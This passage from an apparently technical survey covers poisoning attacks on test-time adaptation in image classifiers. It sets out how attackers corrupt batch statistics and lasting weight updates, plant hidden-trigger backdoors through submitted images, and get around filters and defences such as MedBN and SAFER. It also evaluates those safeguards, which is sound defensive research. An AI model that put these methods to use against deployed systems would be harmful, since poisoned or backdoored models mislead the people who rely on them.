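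The theorem limits only how far the centre can move, and that limit may not be small. The scale ρ is still an average, so a single extreme value can make it as large as the attacker wants. The proof also treats the benign values as fixed, but in a deep network the attack on one layer changes the benign activations that reach the next.

The contaminated batch shows the difference between centre and scale. If the benign activations follow a bell curve, the 5% of outliers move the median only from 0 to 0.07. The scale becomes

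ρ = √(19.95 + (1 − 0.07)²) ≈ 4.56

which is slightly larger than the ordinary standard deviation under the same attack. Park and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces the scale with the median distance from the median. The table shows what each choice does to the same batch.

| Normalisation | Centre | Scale | A benign 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean, no attacker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
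| Batch mean | 1 | 4.47 | 0 |
| Blend with τ = 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.93 | 0.20 |
| MedBN | 0.07 | 4.56 | 0.20 |
| Median deviation | 0.07 | 0.72 | 1.30 |

MedBN keeps benign values centred but shrinks them to about a fifth of their proper size. The median-deviation variant protects both the centre and the scale. However, for normally distributed values, the median deviation is about 0.67 of the standard deviation, so even without an attacker the layer's outputs are about 1.5 times as large as those the later layers were trained on. The paper's formula doesn't correct for this, which may explain part of the variant's poor accuracy.

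### MedBN's results

Park and colleagues ran the Distribution Invading Attack at the highest corruption strength, with 40 malicious images out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and 20 out of 200 on ImageNet-C. In these "instant" attacks, the model has adapted only to clean batches before the malicious one arrives. The table shows the results for models that adapt their statistics but not their weights. The "attacked" column gives the error on benign images under an indiscriminate attack, and the last column the success rate of the targeted attack.

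| Dataset | Normalisation | Error, no attack | Error, attacked | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean | 14.9% | 31.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 15.2% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median deviation | 18.4% | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean | 40.1% | 59.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 40.8% | 48.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median deviation | 46.1% | 53.4% | 0.1% |
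| ImageNet-C | Mean | 66.6% | 81.5% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.6% | 69.7% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Median deviation | 85.1% | 85.0% | 0.3% |

A frozen ResNet-50 has an error of about 82% on ImageNet-C at this strength. The indiscriminate attack therefore removed almost all the benefit of adapting, while MedBN lost three points of accuracy and kept the rest of the benefit. The median-deviation variant isn't worth using on this dataset, because its error without an attack was higher than that of both the frozen network and ordinary normalisation under attack.

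MedBN also did better than the combined defence of Wu and colleagues, under which the targeted attack still succeeded 32.2% of the time on ImageNet-C. Park and colleagues found a similar result when the model had to label every pixel of a street scene. With one malicious image in a batch of three, the attacker changed a chosen pixel's label 69.2% of the time against ordinary normalisation and never against MedBN.

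MedBN probably works this well, even though its scale inflates in the example, because the attack builds up through the layers. Park and colleagues found that malicious activations look normal in the early layers and become outliers only deeper in the network. With MedBN, the malicious activations stayed close to the benign ones even in the deep layers, so the extreme values that would inflate the scale mostly didn't appear.

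MedBN's protection weakens well before the attacker controls half the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, the targeted attack succeeded against MedBN 7.1% of the time with 10 malicious images, 19.2% with 40 and 38.3% with 80. With ordinary normalisation, the rates were 21.6%, 84.0% and 99.5%.

In a "cumulative" attack, every batch contains malicious images. For Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the error under indiscriminate attack was 35.7%, compared with 28.1% when a single batch was poisoned. With MedBN, the error rose from 20.3% to 25.8%, so MedBN reduced the damage but didn't stop it from accumulating in the weights. The targeted attack's success rate against MedBN stayed almost the same, at 18.8% compared with 18.4%.

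### Was the attack strong enough?

Park and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty to keep the median of the malicious activations close to the benign median. Against Tent with MedBN, it succeeded only 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. This is weak evidence of robustness, although they took it as support for their defence. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. The penalty seems to have weakened the attack itself, since success against ordinary normalisation also fell, from 72.4% to 31.9%.

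The standard attack may also have underestimated the risk, because it relies on gradients. A small change to any activation other than the median itself does not change the median, so the gradient through the median is zero for almost all the activations the attacker controls. This effect, called gradient masking, hides the direction of a successful attack but does not rule one out. According to *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), white-box tests that differentiate through an adapting model are prone to this problem, and researchers have to tailor them to each defence.

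Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, avoided the masking by preparing their malicious images on the original model with ordinary batch normalisation, where the gradients are informative, and then using them against MedBN. Their grey-box attacker never sees other users' images and plans the attack using the attacker's own images as stand-ins. The attack also has a different goal, which is to make the adapted model give the same wrong label to every image containing the attacker's mark, such as a patch on a physical object.

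On CIFAR-10-C, this attack made the model mislabel 72% to 84% of marked images with MedBN, compared with 79% to 96% with ordinary normalisation, so MedBN offered little protection. The attacker did not need any of the privileged access that Wu and colleagues had assumed.

However, the attacker supplied half of every batch in this test, and the median theorem gives no guarantee once m reaches n/2. Nguyen and Nguyen also tried smaller shares, but report those results only for ordinary normalisation, where success averaged about 38% with the attacker's share usually near 10%. At a share of 20%, Park and colleagues' own attack from the initial weights succeeded only 11.2% of the time against Tent with MedBN. The 2026 result shows that the low success rates against MedBN don't hold for every attack, but it leaves open how well MedBN would resist the same method with a tenth of the batch.

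### Models without batch normalisation

This attack is possible only when one image's normalisation depends on other images. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, so they are not vulnerable to it, and neither are convolutional networks that use group normalisation. Transformer language models are not vulnerable either, because they normalise each token's activations separately. This attack also fails against networks that have batch-normalisation layers but keep their training statistics, and against methods that adapt to one image and then discard the update.

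Even when a model processes images one at a time, one user's images can affect a later user's results. This can happen with MixNorm, a method described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. MixNorm estimates statistics for each image, so it works with any batch size, but it then refines those estimates with a moving average over earlier images.

Replacing batch normalisation also doesn't protect the gradient step. If a model updates its weights on a loss averaged over the batch, every image still contributes to the update. For models without batch normalisation, Wu and colleagues' attack has to work through that update, so the attacker must include the adaptation step in the calculation and can't use the one-level shortcut.

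## Attacks that poison lasting parameter updates

Robust normalisation limits how much an attacker can affect other images in the same batch. It protects much less against poisoned weight updates, which an online method keeps after the attack ends.

After an attack stops, clean images from honest users may repair the damage or deepen it. In the earlier two-class model, which gives the right class a probability of 0.7, an entropy step on a clean image widens the gap between the logits from 0.847 to 1.025. If poisoning first lowers the gap from 0.847 to 0.347, the model still prefers the right class, so the clean image raises the gap to 0.431 and undoes some of the harm. If poisoning instead lowers the gap to −0.153, the model prefers the wrong class, and the same image moves the gap to −0.191, which makes the error worse.

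### Poison that arrives first

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* introduced TePA, an attack in which the attacker never sees the target's weights, gradients or outputs. The attacker knows which adaptation method the target uses and has images similar to the target's training data. The attacker trains a separate model on those images, uses it to craft poisoned images, and relies on them to mislead the target too. In the main experiments, the target received all the poisoned images before any benign ones.

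The poison depends on the target model's training objective. Against rotation-based test-time training, the attacker alters an image so that the substitute model predicts the wrong angle for all four rotated versions. The target then takes a large step on the rotation loss, which changes layers it also uses to recognise objects. Against Tent and a pseudo-label method called RPL, the attacker makes the prediction as uncertain as possible.

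DUA, the fourth method tested, takes no gradient steps. It keeps a running average of its normalisation statistics:

μ_t = (1 − m_t)μ_{t−1} + m_t·μ_new

The weight m_t of each new image starts near 0.1 and falls towards 0.005. Here the attacker only had to add random noise to ordinary images. Ten of them lowered accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 photographs from 76.2% to 41.8%. (The paper's introduction attributes this drop to test-time training, but the figures belong to DUA.)

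The falling weights explain why so few images were enough. Multiplying the weights out shows that the first ten images make up about 55% of the running average. By the same calculation, the poison's share falls to about 14% after 100 clean images and 2% after 500, so accuracy should recover. In a test on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, 500 clean images restored DUA's accuracy to about 66%, whether the attacker had sent 50 poisoned images or 500. When the 500 clean images came before 500 poisoned ones, accuracy ended at 44.4%.

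Test-time training was easier to damage than Tent or RPL, probably because it updates the whole feature extractor. On blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, the frozen network was 61.9% accurate. After test-time training on 50 poisoned images, accuracy was 30.9%, and after 100 it was 27.0%. Adapting to 5,000 clean images first raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. Tent lost 12.5 points under fog and 15.2 under reduced contrast, but only after 40 poisoned batches of 200 images each.

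An attacker can rarely be sure of reaching a service before everyone else, so the TePA experiments also mixed poison into the stream at random. With a 20% chance of poison, Tent lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the corruption.

Adversarial training stopped the attack on test-time training, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long. JPEG compression, coarser colours and random resizing did not stop the attack.

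### Attacking without the right answers

Many attacks use the correct labels of the images they try to spoil. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that a real attacker would not have them. Their Feature Collapse Attack starts from a way of splitting up the risk that a model F is wrong about an image x, or would be wrong after a small change to it:

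risk = P(F(x) ≠ y) + P(some nearby x̃ has F(x̃) ≠ F(x)) · P(F(x) = y)

The correct label y appears only in the first term and the last factor, neither of which depends on the altered image x̃. The remaining factor compares two of the model's own predictions, so the attacker can optimize it without knowing y. The product is exact only if how easily a prediction flips is unrelated to whether it is correct. That is doubtful, because images near a class boundary are both easier to flip and more often misclassified, but the formula still shows why an attacker doesn't need labels.

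On CIFAR-10-C, the attack raised Tent's error from 21.6% to 38.3% for a small network, MobileNet. The Distribution Invading Attack raised it to 35.1% with correct labels but only to 22.6% with pseudo-labels. On ImageNet-C, the label-free attack raised Tent's error from 53.0% to 70.0%, nearly matching the 70.4% from the attack with labels.

These figures are little evidence of whether the harm lasts beyond the attacked batch. On CIFAR-10-C, error rose just as much, from 21.0% to 39.3%, when the model recomputed its batch statistics but did not update its weights. Most of the harm probably came through those statistics and would end with the batch.

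Rifat and colleagues call existing defences "almost ineffective", but adversarial training is a partial exception. It held Tent's error under attack to 18.0% on CIFAR-10-C when the attack used the same kind of pixel change as the training. However, on CIFAR-100-C, adversarial training raised Tent's error without any attack from 30.9% to 41.6%.

### Sending the model's mistakes back to it

An attacker can poison a model's updates without altering any images. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes such an attack, called "Reusing Incorrect Predictions", which needs only a set of labelled images and the target's predicted labels. The attacker submits images of one class, keeps those that the model gets wrong, and submits them again.

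Each time the attacker resubmits a misclassified image, the model trains on its own wrong answer. Many methods also train on randomly altered copies of the image, which spread the error to similar images. The class boundary moves, the model misclassifies more images from the same class, and the attacker can resubmit those too. In a simulation with two bell curves, the classifier collapsed only when the attacker reused mistakes and the model trained on altered copies. Without the copies, the boundary moved but the classifier still predicted that class.

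Hoang and colleagues sent 500 batches of 64 images to each method. The table gives the error averaged over all classes and the whole run. The ROID method mixes some of the original weights back in after each update.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attacked | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 53.5% |
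| TRIBE | 45.4% | 55.0% | 36.1% | 56.9% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% | 46.2% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |

Every attacked method did worse than the frozen network on CIFAR-100-C but still did better on CIFAR-10-C, because the frozen network performed so poorly on the noise in this test. The effect was smaller on ImageNet-C, where PeTTA had the largest increase, from 74.4% to 81.7%.

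The older methods, EATA and CoTTA, resisted the attack comparatively well on CIFAR-10-C. EATA doesn't train on altered copies, and CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from the slow teacher. In separate tests on a simple baseline, stronger alterations made the attack more effective, while teacher labels and slower updates made it less effective. Keeping the model close to its original weights or training data also helped, but none of these measures eliminated the risk.

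The attack requires very little knowledge, but the attacker has to fill the stream with traffic for a long time, which a busy service might detect or prevent. People could still cause a milder version by accident if they kept resubmitting photographs that an app had misidentified.

### What a realistic attacker can see and do

Su and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test of poisoning:

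1. The attacker has only grey-box access and never sees the current weights.
2. The attacker can't see or use other people's inputs.
3. The poison must arrive while the model is adapting, among benign inputs, and not all at once beforehand.

In the tests, poisoned batches came between benign ones. This tests persistence more strictly than mixing poisoned and benign samples in the same batch, because the poison has to change something that lasts until the next batch.

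The attacker's first problem is that the model keeps changing. Su and colleagues have the attacker keep a surrogate, a local copy that starts from the public weights and learns to imitate the live model. Each time the service answers one of the attacker's own queries, the attacker compares its class probabilities p with the surrogate's probabilities q and trains the surrogate to reduce

½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)], where KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c/q_c)

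This quantity is zero when the two models agree exactly. The poisoned images also serve as the queries, so copying the model requires no extra traffic. However, the service must return a probability for every class, and many return only a label.

For some targets, poison did much more damage when the attacker followed the live model. In one attack on EATA, poison prepared on the initial weights raised the error to 23.3%, compared with 45.2% for poison prepared on the surrogate and 52.3% for poison prepared on the live weights.

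The attacker also has to worsen the model's predictions on other people's images, which the attacker never sees. Su and colleagues first considered using the attacker's own clean images as substitutes. But the resulting poison had internal features unlike those of ordinary images, so training on it barely changed how the model handled ordinary images. The poison could still disturb the batch statistics, but this didn't affect benign images that arrived in a separate batch.

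Their solution is to make each poisoned image fool the surrogate while its features stay close to those of the clean original. For each layer l, they summarise the features of the clean and poisoned versions by their means and covariances, treat these as two bell-curve distributions N_l and Ñ_l, and minimise

L_attack + (1/L) Σ λ_l·KL(N_l‖Ñ_l)

where L is the number of layers and the weight λ_l grows while the features differ. The reasoning is that if poisoned and benign images have the same distribution of features, an error that the model learns on one group should carry over to the other. Matching means and covariances doesn't guarantee this, but it worked well in practice. In the same attack on EATA, the error was 20.2% without feature matching and 45.2% with it.

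### Uncertain poison and confident poison

The choice of L_attack depends on the defence. The high-entropy attack aims for a prediction that gives the correct class no probability and spreads it evenly over the wrong classes, so with ten classes each wrong class gets about 11%. Su and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the large updates that uncertain images cause. An exact tie would produce no entropy gradient, so the attack presumably works because in practice one wrong class has a small lead, which entropy minimisation then increases.

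This attack works well against methods that learn from every image, such as Tent and RPL. A filter that skips uncertain predictions, like EATA's, removes much of the poisoned data.

The low-entropy attack gets past that filter by making the model confident in a wrong class. If all the poison favoured the same class, methods that give less weight to over-represented classes would reduce its effect. The attacker therefore pairs each true class with a different wrong one, choosing pairs the model already tends to confuse.

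The table shows the error on other users' images in CIFAR-10-C. The frozen network's error was 43.8%.

| Method | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

On ImageNet-C, the high-entropy attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0% and SAR's from 61.3% to 72.6%. CoTTA's error rose only from 63.0% to 63.8%, and ROID's from 53.4% to 57.7%. All four still had lower error than the frozen network, at 82.1%.

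### Are these methods safer than they seemed?

Su and colleagues conclude that many adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work implied. When they restricted the older attacks to their three conditions, the attacks lost much of their effect. Under those conditions, the Distribution Invading Attack raised error on CIFAR-10-C only to 26.0% for Tent and 17.7% for CoTTA. An attacker who can't access the victims' images or add samples to their batch can only cause harm through the weights, which CoTTA and ROID update conservatively.

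Their conclusion is reasonable for the attacks they tried, and the tests favored the attacker in some ways. The attacker poisoned half the stream and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the limit in the less visible attacks of Wu and colleagues. When only a tenth of the stream was poisoned, the high-entropy attack still raised Tent's error from 20.7% to 39.2%. But the low-entropy attack raised EATA's error only from 18.0% to 22.2%, and SAR's from 19.0% to 19.9%.

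However, Su and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for CoTTA or ROID. On ImageNet-C, a standard method for making adversarial examples harmed both methods more than either new attack did, raising CoTTA's error to 68.8% and ROID's to 59.9%. Resubmitting inputs that the model had misclassified also hurt ROID badly on CIFAR-100-C, although that attacker sent far more poisoned inputs in a row. Low error under one attack is therefore only weak evidence of safety against others.

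Su and colleagues found that training on altered copies of images protects against crafted images, while Hoang and colleagues found that it helps errors spread when misclassified images are resubmitted. Small random changes can disrupt a crafted pattern, but the resubmitted images are unaltered photographs, which have no such pattern.

### A hidden trigger

These attacks all lower accuracy broadly or suppress a whole class, which an operator might notice. Nguyen and Nguyen's 2026 attack, which also worked against MedBN, instead aims to change predictions only for images that carry the attacker's mark. To create such a backdoor in ordinary machine learning, an attacker would have to tamper with the training data or weights before deployment, but here the attacker only submits images to a model that was clean when deployed.

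Each batch the attacker rehearses on contains marked images, the subtly altered images the attacker will later submit, and untouched stand-ins for other people's images. One loss is low when the model gives the marked images the attacker's chosen label. A second loss, meant to keep the attack hidden, measures how far predictions on the untouched images move from what they would be in a clean batch.

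The two losses pulled in opposing directions in 99.9% of the optimisation steps. Simply adding them together reduced the success rate from 87.4% to 37.7%, where success means that a marked image gets the chosen label. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore put the attack first. They start from its gradient a and add a correction r for stealth, whose length is at most a fraction γ of the length of a. For the combined direction d = a + r,

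a·d ≥ ‖a‖² − ‖a‖‖r‖ ≥ (1 − γ)‖a‖²

When γ is below 1, this is positive, so a small enough step against d lowers the attack loss. Clipping the pixel changes to their limit can break this guarantee, but that happened in only about 3% of steps. The average success rate rose to 91.0%.

The attack worked about as well on datasets with more classes as it did on CIFAR-10-C. The attacker again supplied half of every batch, and success rates across five adaptation methods and two kinds of mark were 67–93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88–97% on ImageNet-C. Without an attack, the models gave the chosen label to at most 3.6% of marked images. A nearly invisible mark that slightly warps the image also succeeded at least 81% of the time on CIFAR-10-C.

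Nguyen and Nguyen measured stealth using signals that an operator could check without labels, so their results don't show that ordinary accuracy stays normal. The mix of predicted classes stayed close to the unattacked mix, with a KL divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the Feature Collapse Attack. But the stealth loss barely improved the spread of the model's confidence or the consistency of its predictions when an image is slightly altered, so an operator who monitors consistency might still notice the attack.

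Of the tested defences, entropy filters failed because the attacker's images produced more confident predictions than benign ones. CoTTA cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose back to about 41% when the attacker added simple variations to the images. A method that tries to remove triggers from incoming images lowered the success rate from 79–93% to 51–66%.

The attack works through shared batch statistics, so the marked image has to be in the same batch as the attacker's images. These success rates therefore don't show that adaptation leaves a lasting backdoor in the weights.

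### The attacks compared

The table gives a typical result for each attack. The networks, corruptions and amounts of poison differ, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks. All the results come from ordinary image classifiers, not vision-language models such as CLIP.

| Attack | What the attacker can access | When the poison arrives | Target | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TePA | Name of the adaptation method and similar training data | Mostly before benign images | Accuracy for everyone | DUA on CIFAR-100: accuracy fell from 76.2% to 41.8% |
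| Feature Collapse Attack | Initial weights, but no correct labels | During adaptation | Accuracy for everyone | Tent on CIFAR-10-C: error rose from 21.6% to 38.3% |
| Reusing Incorrect Predictions | Predicted labels and a labelled image set | Continuously, over 500 batches | One class | ROID on CIFAR-100-C: error rose from 28.9% to 47.3% |
| High-entropy attack | Initial weights and class probabilities for the attacker's own images | Between benign batches | Accuracy for everyone | CIFAR-10-C: error rose from 19.7% to 73.9% for Tent, and from 16.5% to 17.5% for CoTTA |
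| Low-entropy attack | Same as for the high-entropy attack | Between benign batches | Accuracy for everyone | EATA on CIFAR-10-C: error rose from 18.0% to 45.2% |
| Hidden trigger | Initial weights | In the same batch as the marked images | Images with the attacker's mark | CIFAR-10-C: 79–96% of marked images got the chosen label |

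## Filtering, averaging and resetting as safeguards in image models

Robust normalisation protects the statistics of a batch. Most other safeguards control the updates by limiting which images the model learns from, how fast its weights move, or how long a change lasts. Researchers designed most of these safeguards to stop models from learning their own mistakes, so they rely on assumptions about harmful inputs that an attacker can break.

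### Filters and confident poison

An entropy filter relies on harmful images leaving the model uncertain. Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with the Distribution Invading Attack, using 40 malicious images in each batch of 200. They tried ETA's entropy filter and SoTTA's similar filter, which drops images whose top class has a low probability. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained.

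Suppose a filter keeps a share b of the benign images and a share m of the malicious ones. Then

40m/(40m + 160b) ≥ 0.15, so m/b ≥ 0.71

A malicious image was therefore at least 71% as likely to pass as a benign one.

Most malicious images passed the filter because the model was confident about them. The filter checks only the model's confidence on each image, while the attacker chooses these images for their effect on other images. The attack may also produce this confidence as a side effect, because malicious activations become outliers in the deep layers, and extreme activations there tend to widen the gaps between logits. The malicious images also produced small gradients, so SAR's protection against large, noisy gradients didn't help much either.

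Filters also act too late to protect the batch statistics. The model has to pass an image through all its normalisation layers before it can compute the image's entropy. By then the image has already affected the other images in the batch, and the filter can only keep it out of the gradient step. The targeted attack succeeded 75.1% of the time against ETA, compared with 72.4% against Tent, which has no filter. It succeeded 21.5% of the time against SoTTA, but SoTTA also averages its normalisation statistics over time. Averaging without any filter reduced the rate to 18.2%.

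### Which safeguards stopped poisoned updates

Filters are more likely to work when poisoned inputs do their harm by changing the model's weights. Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added safeguards one after another. The table shows the error on other users' images. The frozen network's error was 43.8%.

| Safeguards added | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
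|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Filter and altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Filter, altered copies and slow averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Random restoration only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The filter used a strict entropy threshold of 0.05 log C, where C is the number of classes. This is an eighth of EATA's usual threshold. With ten classes, the model has to be about 98% sure of an image's label to learn from it. The filter removed much of the poisoned data that the model was uncertain about. But under the low-entropy attack, which is designed to pass such filters, the model still did worse than if it had never adapted.

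Training the model to give each image and its randomly altered copies the same prediction made the largest difference to the low-entropy attack. The idea is that small changes will disrupt the attacker's pattern. However, the attacker in this test optimised the images without those changes, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguard would resist someone who prepared for it.

Nguyen and Nguyen give a reason to doubt CoTTA's averaging as a safeguard. Their attack regained much of its success against CoTTA when they blurred, cropped or flipped the crafted images, even though they hadn't optimised it against the averaging. They suggest that patterns that survive such changes keep pushing the model in the same direction, while updates from fragile patterns cancel out over time.

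The last combinations brought the error close to 19.7%, which is Tent's error without an attack. But Su and colleagues added the safeguards in a fixed order, so we can't tell from the table how well slow averaging works without altered copies. They also don't report each combination's error on a clean stream, which would show how much accuracy the safeguards sacrifice.

### How much poison an average absorbs

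Slow averaging protects best against brief attacks. CoTTA's teacher keeps α = 0.999 of its weights at each step and takes the other 0.001 from the student. Suppose poisoning displaces the student's weights by d. If the displacement lasts for one step, the teacher moves by only 0.001d. If it lasts for n steps, the teacher moves by

(1 − α)(1 + α + … + αⁿ⁻¹)d = (1 − αⁿ)d

This is 9.5% of d after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. A test stopped after 300 steps would show only 26% of the eventual effect.

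A single poisoned update can displace the student for many steps because the student keeps its weights between steps. The teacher's pseudo-labels may pull the student back, but they become less reliable as poisoned updates shift the teacher. If the attacker displaces the student by d at one step in ten and the student recovers each time, the teacher's displacement levels off at around d/10. A larger d would raise that level, just as a more extreme activation moves a batch mean further.

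Random restoration limits the student's displacement more directly. In CoTTA and in the ablation, each weight has a 1% chance per step of returning to its original value, so a poisoned weight has an even chance of lasting 69 steps. If an attacker moves a weight by s at every step, its average displacement x changes as

x ← 0.99(x + s)

and levels off at 99s. Without restoration, and with nothing else opposing the attack, the displacement would keep growing. Restoration therefore assumes that about a hundred steps' worth of poison is tolerable. That may be why it reduced the damage in the ablation when used alone but left plenty of it.

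### Full and partial resets

A full reset removes every poisoned change, including unnoticed ones. It works whatever the poison looks like, as long as an attacker can't do too much harm before the next reset. RDumb usually resets every 1,000 steps. That interval may be too long, since 40 poisoned batches lowered Tent's accuracy under fog by 12.5 points. An attacker who struck just after a reset could leave other users with a damaged model for up to 960 more steps, then repeat the attack after the next reset.

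Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, replace the fixed schedule with a check for collapse. For each batch, they average the logits, convert the average into class probabilities p̂ and compute

C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c

C is entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate on a few classes. The system resets when C exceeds its running average. It resets more layers when C exceeds the average by more, starting from the output, because earlier research found that ordinary label errors damage the last layers first.

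Lim and colleagues tested only natural changes in the images, and their check would probably miss some attacks. The low-entropy attack doesn't favour any one class, so the predictions could be badly wrong but still evenly spread, and C would not detect the problem. An attacker could also damage early layers that a partial reset doesn't restore.

To avoid losing useful knowledge, the method stores averages of the adapted weights and pulls important weights back towards them after a reset. This creates another risk, because if poisoned inputs affected those averages, pulling weights back towards them could restore some of the poisoning's effect.

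An attacker might also trigger resets, for example by sending batches that all show the same kind of object. This would probably do less harm, since accuracy improved in the one test where Lim and colleagues made their system reset more readily than it needed to.

### Comparing altered views with SAFER

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, from June 2026, introduces SAFER, which changes the predictions that an adaptation method learns from. It needs no training of its own and can wrap existing methods. The tests used Tent, pseudo-labelling and a self-distillation method called TSD. For each batch, SAFER does the following:

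1. It makes four randomly altered copies of every image. Each alteration includes a blur or another filter that removes fine detail, since much of an attacker's pattern is fine detail.
2. It runs all five views through the network and measures how strongly each view's internal features correlate with those of the other views, averaged over the batch.
3. It drops the view with the lowest average correlation and weights the others by their scores, counting negative scores as zero.
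4. It gives the weighted average prediction to the wrapped method, which uses it in its normal loss.

Suppose the original images score 0.2 and the altered views score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. SAFER drops the original and gives the other views weights of 0.21, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.29. This assumes that the original carries the attack at full strength, while the alterations weaken it enough for the other views to agree with each other. SAFER applies one set of weights to the whole batch, so an attacker's images can influence which view it drops for everyone else.

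The table shows Tent's average accuracy on PACS, a set of images in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches.

| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with five equally weighted views | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

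SAFER clearly helped, but JPEG compression alone provided most of the improvement. Choosing and weighting the views added three points over a plain average when every image was attacked, and less than half a point when half the images were attacked.

These figures are also a poor measure of poisoning, because they include the model's accuracy on the attacked images. If those images did not affect the clean ones, Tent's accuracy on the half-attacked stream would be about halfway between 85.4% and 27.8%, or 56.6%. It was 53.1%, so most of the loss probably came from ordinary evasion and a smaller part from harm to other images.

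The attacker in these tests didn't know about SAFER and prepared the images in advance on a separate model. A stronger attack of the same kind made no difference: on the paintings, SAFER's accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 73.1% under the standard attack. But accuracy collapsed to between 13% and 18% when the attacker calculated gradients through SAFER's random alterations, using one random sample per step. With four samples, it fell to between 6% and 9%. (The supplement puts the starting point at 80–84%, which matches the accuracy without an attack.)

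That attacker knew the defence and also targeted the deployed predictor directly, so the test can't separate the effects of knowledge and access. Since a single sample was enough, access to the predictor probably mattered a great deal. SAFER's results therefore support using it against images prepared on another model, but not against an attacker who can work from the defended model.

### The cost in accuracy and speed

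Filters slow adaptation by discarding data, and the discarded images are often the ones the model finds hardest.

Slow averaging delays useful changes as much as harmful ones. After 100 steps on a new kind of corruption, the teacher has incorporated less than a tenth of the student's changes. Random restoration erases useful updates as often as poisoned ones. Processing CoTTA's altered copies of images also adds computation.

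Lim and colleagues tested these methods over long streams without an attacker. Their benchmark gradually blends corruptions of ImageNet photographs into one another, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| EATA | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
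| ETA with full resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with Lim and colleagues' method | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with full resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with Lim and colleagues' method | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

CoTTA was among the methods that best resisted Su and colleagues' poisoning, but here it was only about half as accurate as the frozen network at the easy level. The comparison doesn't show which part of CoTTA was responsible. ROID resisted that poisoning about as well and adapted far better.

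Full resets gave ETA a net benefit, since it collapsed without them. With ROID, they lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point at the easier levels, because the model had to relearn what it had lost. Their effect also depends on timing. On the hard test, full resets raised ROID's accuracy under the regular schedule but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% when each corruption lasted for a random time.

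SAFER's main drawback is the extra computation it needs. The computation for both the forward and backward passes grows in proportion to the number of views, so the default five views need about five times as much as one. Three views provide most of the benefit with about three times the computation of one. Tent already has trouble keeping up with a fast stream, so either setting could leave more images without an adapted prediction.

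SAFER reduced clean accuracy slightly on PACS but more on OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, where Tent's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 51.2% on artistic images and from 73.4% to 68.6% on photographs. A variant that gives more weight to the original view when the altered views agree with it recovered about two-thirds of the loss on artistic images and half of the loss on photographs. But when every image in the PACS paintings was attacked, the variant's accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 71.7% for standard SAFER.

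## How language models adapt during use

Image classifiers usually have to learn from their own predictions, but a language model can check its predictions against the text it reads. For a text x of T tokens (words or parts of words), the training loss is

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

and the perplexity is e^L.

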